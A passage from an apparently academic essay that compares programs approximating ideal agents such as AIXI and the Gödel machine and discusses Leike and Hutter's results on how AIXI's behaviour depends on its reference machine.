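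*Could any outcome have counted against the theory?* An experiment that does not meet a theorem's conditions can neither refute nor confirm the theorem. Failures are also easy to explain away. If a Bayesian agent predicts badly, the failure can be attributed to a model class that was too poor. When OOPS got stuck for a week, Schmidhuber concluded that its bias toward the puzzle was too weak. Both explanations follow correctly from the theory, but they also mean that no failure can count against the ideal agent.

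A practical prediction derived from the theory can fail. Wang and colleagues predicted that the test results of an agent's whole clade would be a better guide to its descendants' performance than its own score. If their data had shown the opposite, that would have counted against their estimate of self-improving potential, not against the 2003 Gödel machine.

### Six programs compared

The table applies the seven questions to the main programs. Φ-AIXI-CTW is the agent with logical features.

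| Question | OOPS | MC-AIXI-CTW | Sleight | Φ-AIXI-CTW | Darwin and Huxley machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What runs? | The whole search, as defined | An exact mixture over suffix trees, with short, sampled planning | Self-inspection and self-editing, but no reported proof search | Context trees over selected predicates, with sampled planning | Self-editing, with tests in place of proofs |
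| Which guarantee survives? | A bound on search time for the given language and prior | Accurate prediction if the environment has a short memory and fixed rules | No reported rewrite for a theorem to cover | Accurate prediction if the predicates can describe the environment | None for Darwin; Huxley's theorem needs an oracle |
| What did the designers supply? | Recursion instructions, hand boosts and training tasks | Lookahead, context length and exploration for each problem; sensors for Pac-Man | The interpreter; the formal model was unfinished in 2013 | 1,489 predicates and a way to select them | Language models, a starting agent and selection rules |
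| Does the theory's part cause the result? | Unclear without a rival program search | Tree search mattered on two of eight problems; no ablation of the mixture | No result to explain | Predicate selection mattered; the mixture's role is unclear | Darwin's archive and improved editors both seem to help; Huxley led Darwin by 2 tasks in 60 |
| What does more computing power bring? | Less than two extra tokens for a thousandfold increase | Generally better scores, but no convergence on AIXI | No task to measure | Better planning at most, since it cannot supply missing predicates | Huxley gained 41 of 500 tasks in its larger run |
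| Have others repeated it or set the tasks? | A much simpler version with four instructions | Public code, several new versions and tests on random programs | No result to repeat | Its designers set up the main test | Huxley's designers reran Darwin; both use public benchmarks |
| What could have counted against it? | A slow search would only indicate a weak prior | Losing to U-Tree, though this would not refute AIXI | No experiment yet | Losing to U-Tree with the same predicates | No improvement, though this would not refute the 2003 theorem |

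OOPS is the most faithful to its ideal. The Darwin and Huxley machines are the least faithful but have the best evidence of practical use, partly because they replace the proof searcher, the most computationally demanding part of the Gödel machine. Evidence that an implementation is faithful therefore shouldn't count as evidence that it is useful, or vice versa.

### When AIXI itself behaves badly

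The table counts closeness to an ideal in a program's favor. For AIXI, this assumes that the ideal agent would do well if somebody could run it. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI's performance depends on the choice of reference machine, and that a bad choice can make it behave badly for an arbitrarily long time.

The reference machine determines which programs are short and therefore which environments AIXI treats as likely. For an agent that only predicts a computable sequence, switching machines changes the bound on the number of errors by only a constant. This guarantee does not extend to an agent that acts, because its prior also affects which parts of the environment it observes.

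Leike and Hutter's simpler construction, which they call an indifference prior, is for an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and a life of m cycles. It modifies an ordinary reference machine so that every program must begin with a key of m random bits. Wherever the key contains a 1, the new machine reverses the agent's action in that cycle before passing it to the rest of the program. All keys have the same weight, so whatever the agent does, the program is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions. Every action therefore has the same expected value for AIXI throughout its life, and its behavior depends only on how it breaks ties.

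Their other construction, the dogmatic prior, works for an endless life too. Choose any computable policy π, such as always doing nothing. Let ξ be AIXI's usual mixture, and let ν be an environment that behaves just as ξ predicts while the agent follows π but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small number. This is still a valid universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps some weight. As long as the agent follows π, both parts make the same predictions, so no experience can change their relative weights. If rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent expects a deviation to earn at most

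$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.01, AIXI will therefore stick to π as long as ξ gives that policy an expected reward above 0.01. Suppose the agent earns a point for every bit it predicts correctly, and π gets one bit in three right. AIXI will follow π and earn a third of the points, although tossing a coin would earn half. It still predicts the results of its own actions accurately, so the theorem about its predictions still holds.

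An agent that cares only about its next reward is an exception. It succeeds at predicting sequences because later punishment doesn't affect its choices. Bayesian agents also do well in the long run in some restricted classes of environments where no mistake is permanent. But in the class of all computable environments, no remaining optimality result for AIXI is both meaningful and independent of the reference machine. If AIXI has a finite lifetime, then for every policy there is a reference machine that would make AIXI follow it. AIXI built on one reference machine can also score close to the minimum on an intelligence measure that uses a different one.

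Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their machines are unnatural, and their results do not show that AIXI would misbehave on a sensible one. But "sensible" is hard to define. The dogmatic machine can imitate an ordinary one with a short additional program, only 7 bits for ε = 0.01, so requiring this would not rule it out. Also requiring that the ordinary machine can imitate the candidate with a short program would not rule out dogmatic machines for simple policies, and somebody would still have to choose the ordinary machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how short a program each needs to simulate the others, but the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist.

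An approximation's closeness to AIXI is therefore no reason to favor it until its designers specify a prior and justify it. Sterkenburg reaches a similar conclusion about prediction. He thinks the advice to approximate a universal predictor amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and that designers would do better to think hard about their program's inductive bias. He also cites a dilemma that Neth raised in 2023. Defenders of Solomonoff's method can answer the objection that it is incomputable by pointing to approximations, or the objection that it is subjective by pointing to long-run agreement, but they can't do both because the approximations need not agree.

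MC-AIXI-CTW is less exposed to this problem than it may seem, because others can examine its explicit prior over suffix trees and the agent takes many random actions early on. Extra exploration is also the kind of remedy AIXI needs. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with an added exploration component, comes arbitrarily close to optimal on average in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. A program can therefore improve on AIXI in some respects by departing from it.

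BayesExp has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet BayesExp's standard of optimality by walking into a trap with low rewards, because no policy could do better from there. Leike and Hutter leave open which standard a generally intelligent agent should meet.

### What each defense protects

Veness and colleagues defend AIXI as a principle, like minimax in decision theory. In a board game, minimax means choosing the move with the best result if the opponent always replies as well as possible. Nobody can calculate this fully from the opening position in chess, but programs that look a limited number of moves ahead have used the principle for decades. Sterkenburg sets out a similar case for Solomonoff's predictor. Philosophers study norms of rationality that no real person could satisfy, and a predictor with a limit on its computing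 steps approaches the ideal as the limit rises.

This defense supports the claim that AIXI was worth defining and that it can suggest how to build an agent, for example by combining a weighted mixture of models with a search through possible futures. It doesn't support any claim about how well a particular program performs. The comparison with minimax is also imperfect, because the rules of chess fix the minimax value of every position, whereas the best action according to AIXI also depends on the reference machine. A program can also calculate minimax in full for a small game such as tic-tac-toe, so we can measure how much worse a method that uses less computation plays. For a Bayesian agent, a similar comparison is feasible only if the model class and the horizon are small.

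An agent doesn't have to score well to serve as an existence proof. Even mediocre play at Pac-Man is enough to show that AIXI can lead to a working agent, but it doesn't justify calling the agent "scalable" or predicting that later versions will master harder games. An existence proof also requires a working example of the thing claimed. Sleight shows that a running program can inspect and edit itself, but without a single proved rewrite, it is not an existence proof for a Gödel machine.

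Parts of a project can be useful even if the whole is not. The pseudo-counts that helped an agent explore Montezuma's Revenge grew out of work on context trees by some of the same researchers, and Schaul and Schmidhuber made practical use of Levin search when they combined two solvers. Such results are a good reason to fund and read this research, but they are weak evidence for the ideals, since context tree weighting came from data compression and a designer could have combined two solvers without knowing Levin's theorem.

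McDermott criticized how AI researchers named and reported their programs, but he defended ambitious research and wrote that exploring weird ideas was the only way to make progress in AI. Lipton and Steinhardt likewise accept speculation if authors label it clearly. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. The paper compares dropout to sexual reproduction at some length, but only in a section called "Motivation". A paper on an agent inspired by AIXI or the Gödel machine could likewise discuss its ideal in a section labeled as motivation.
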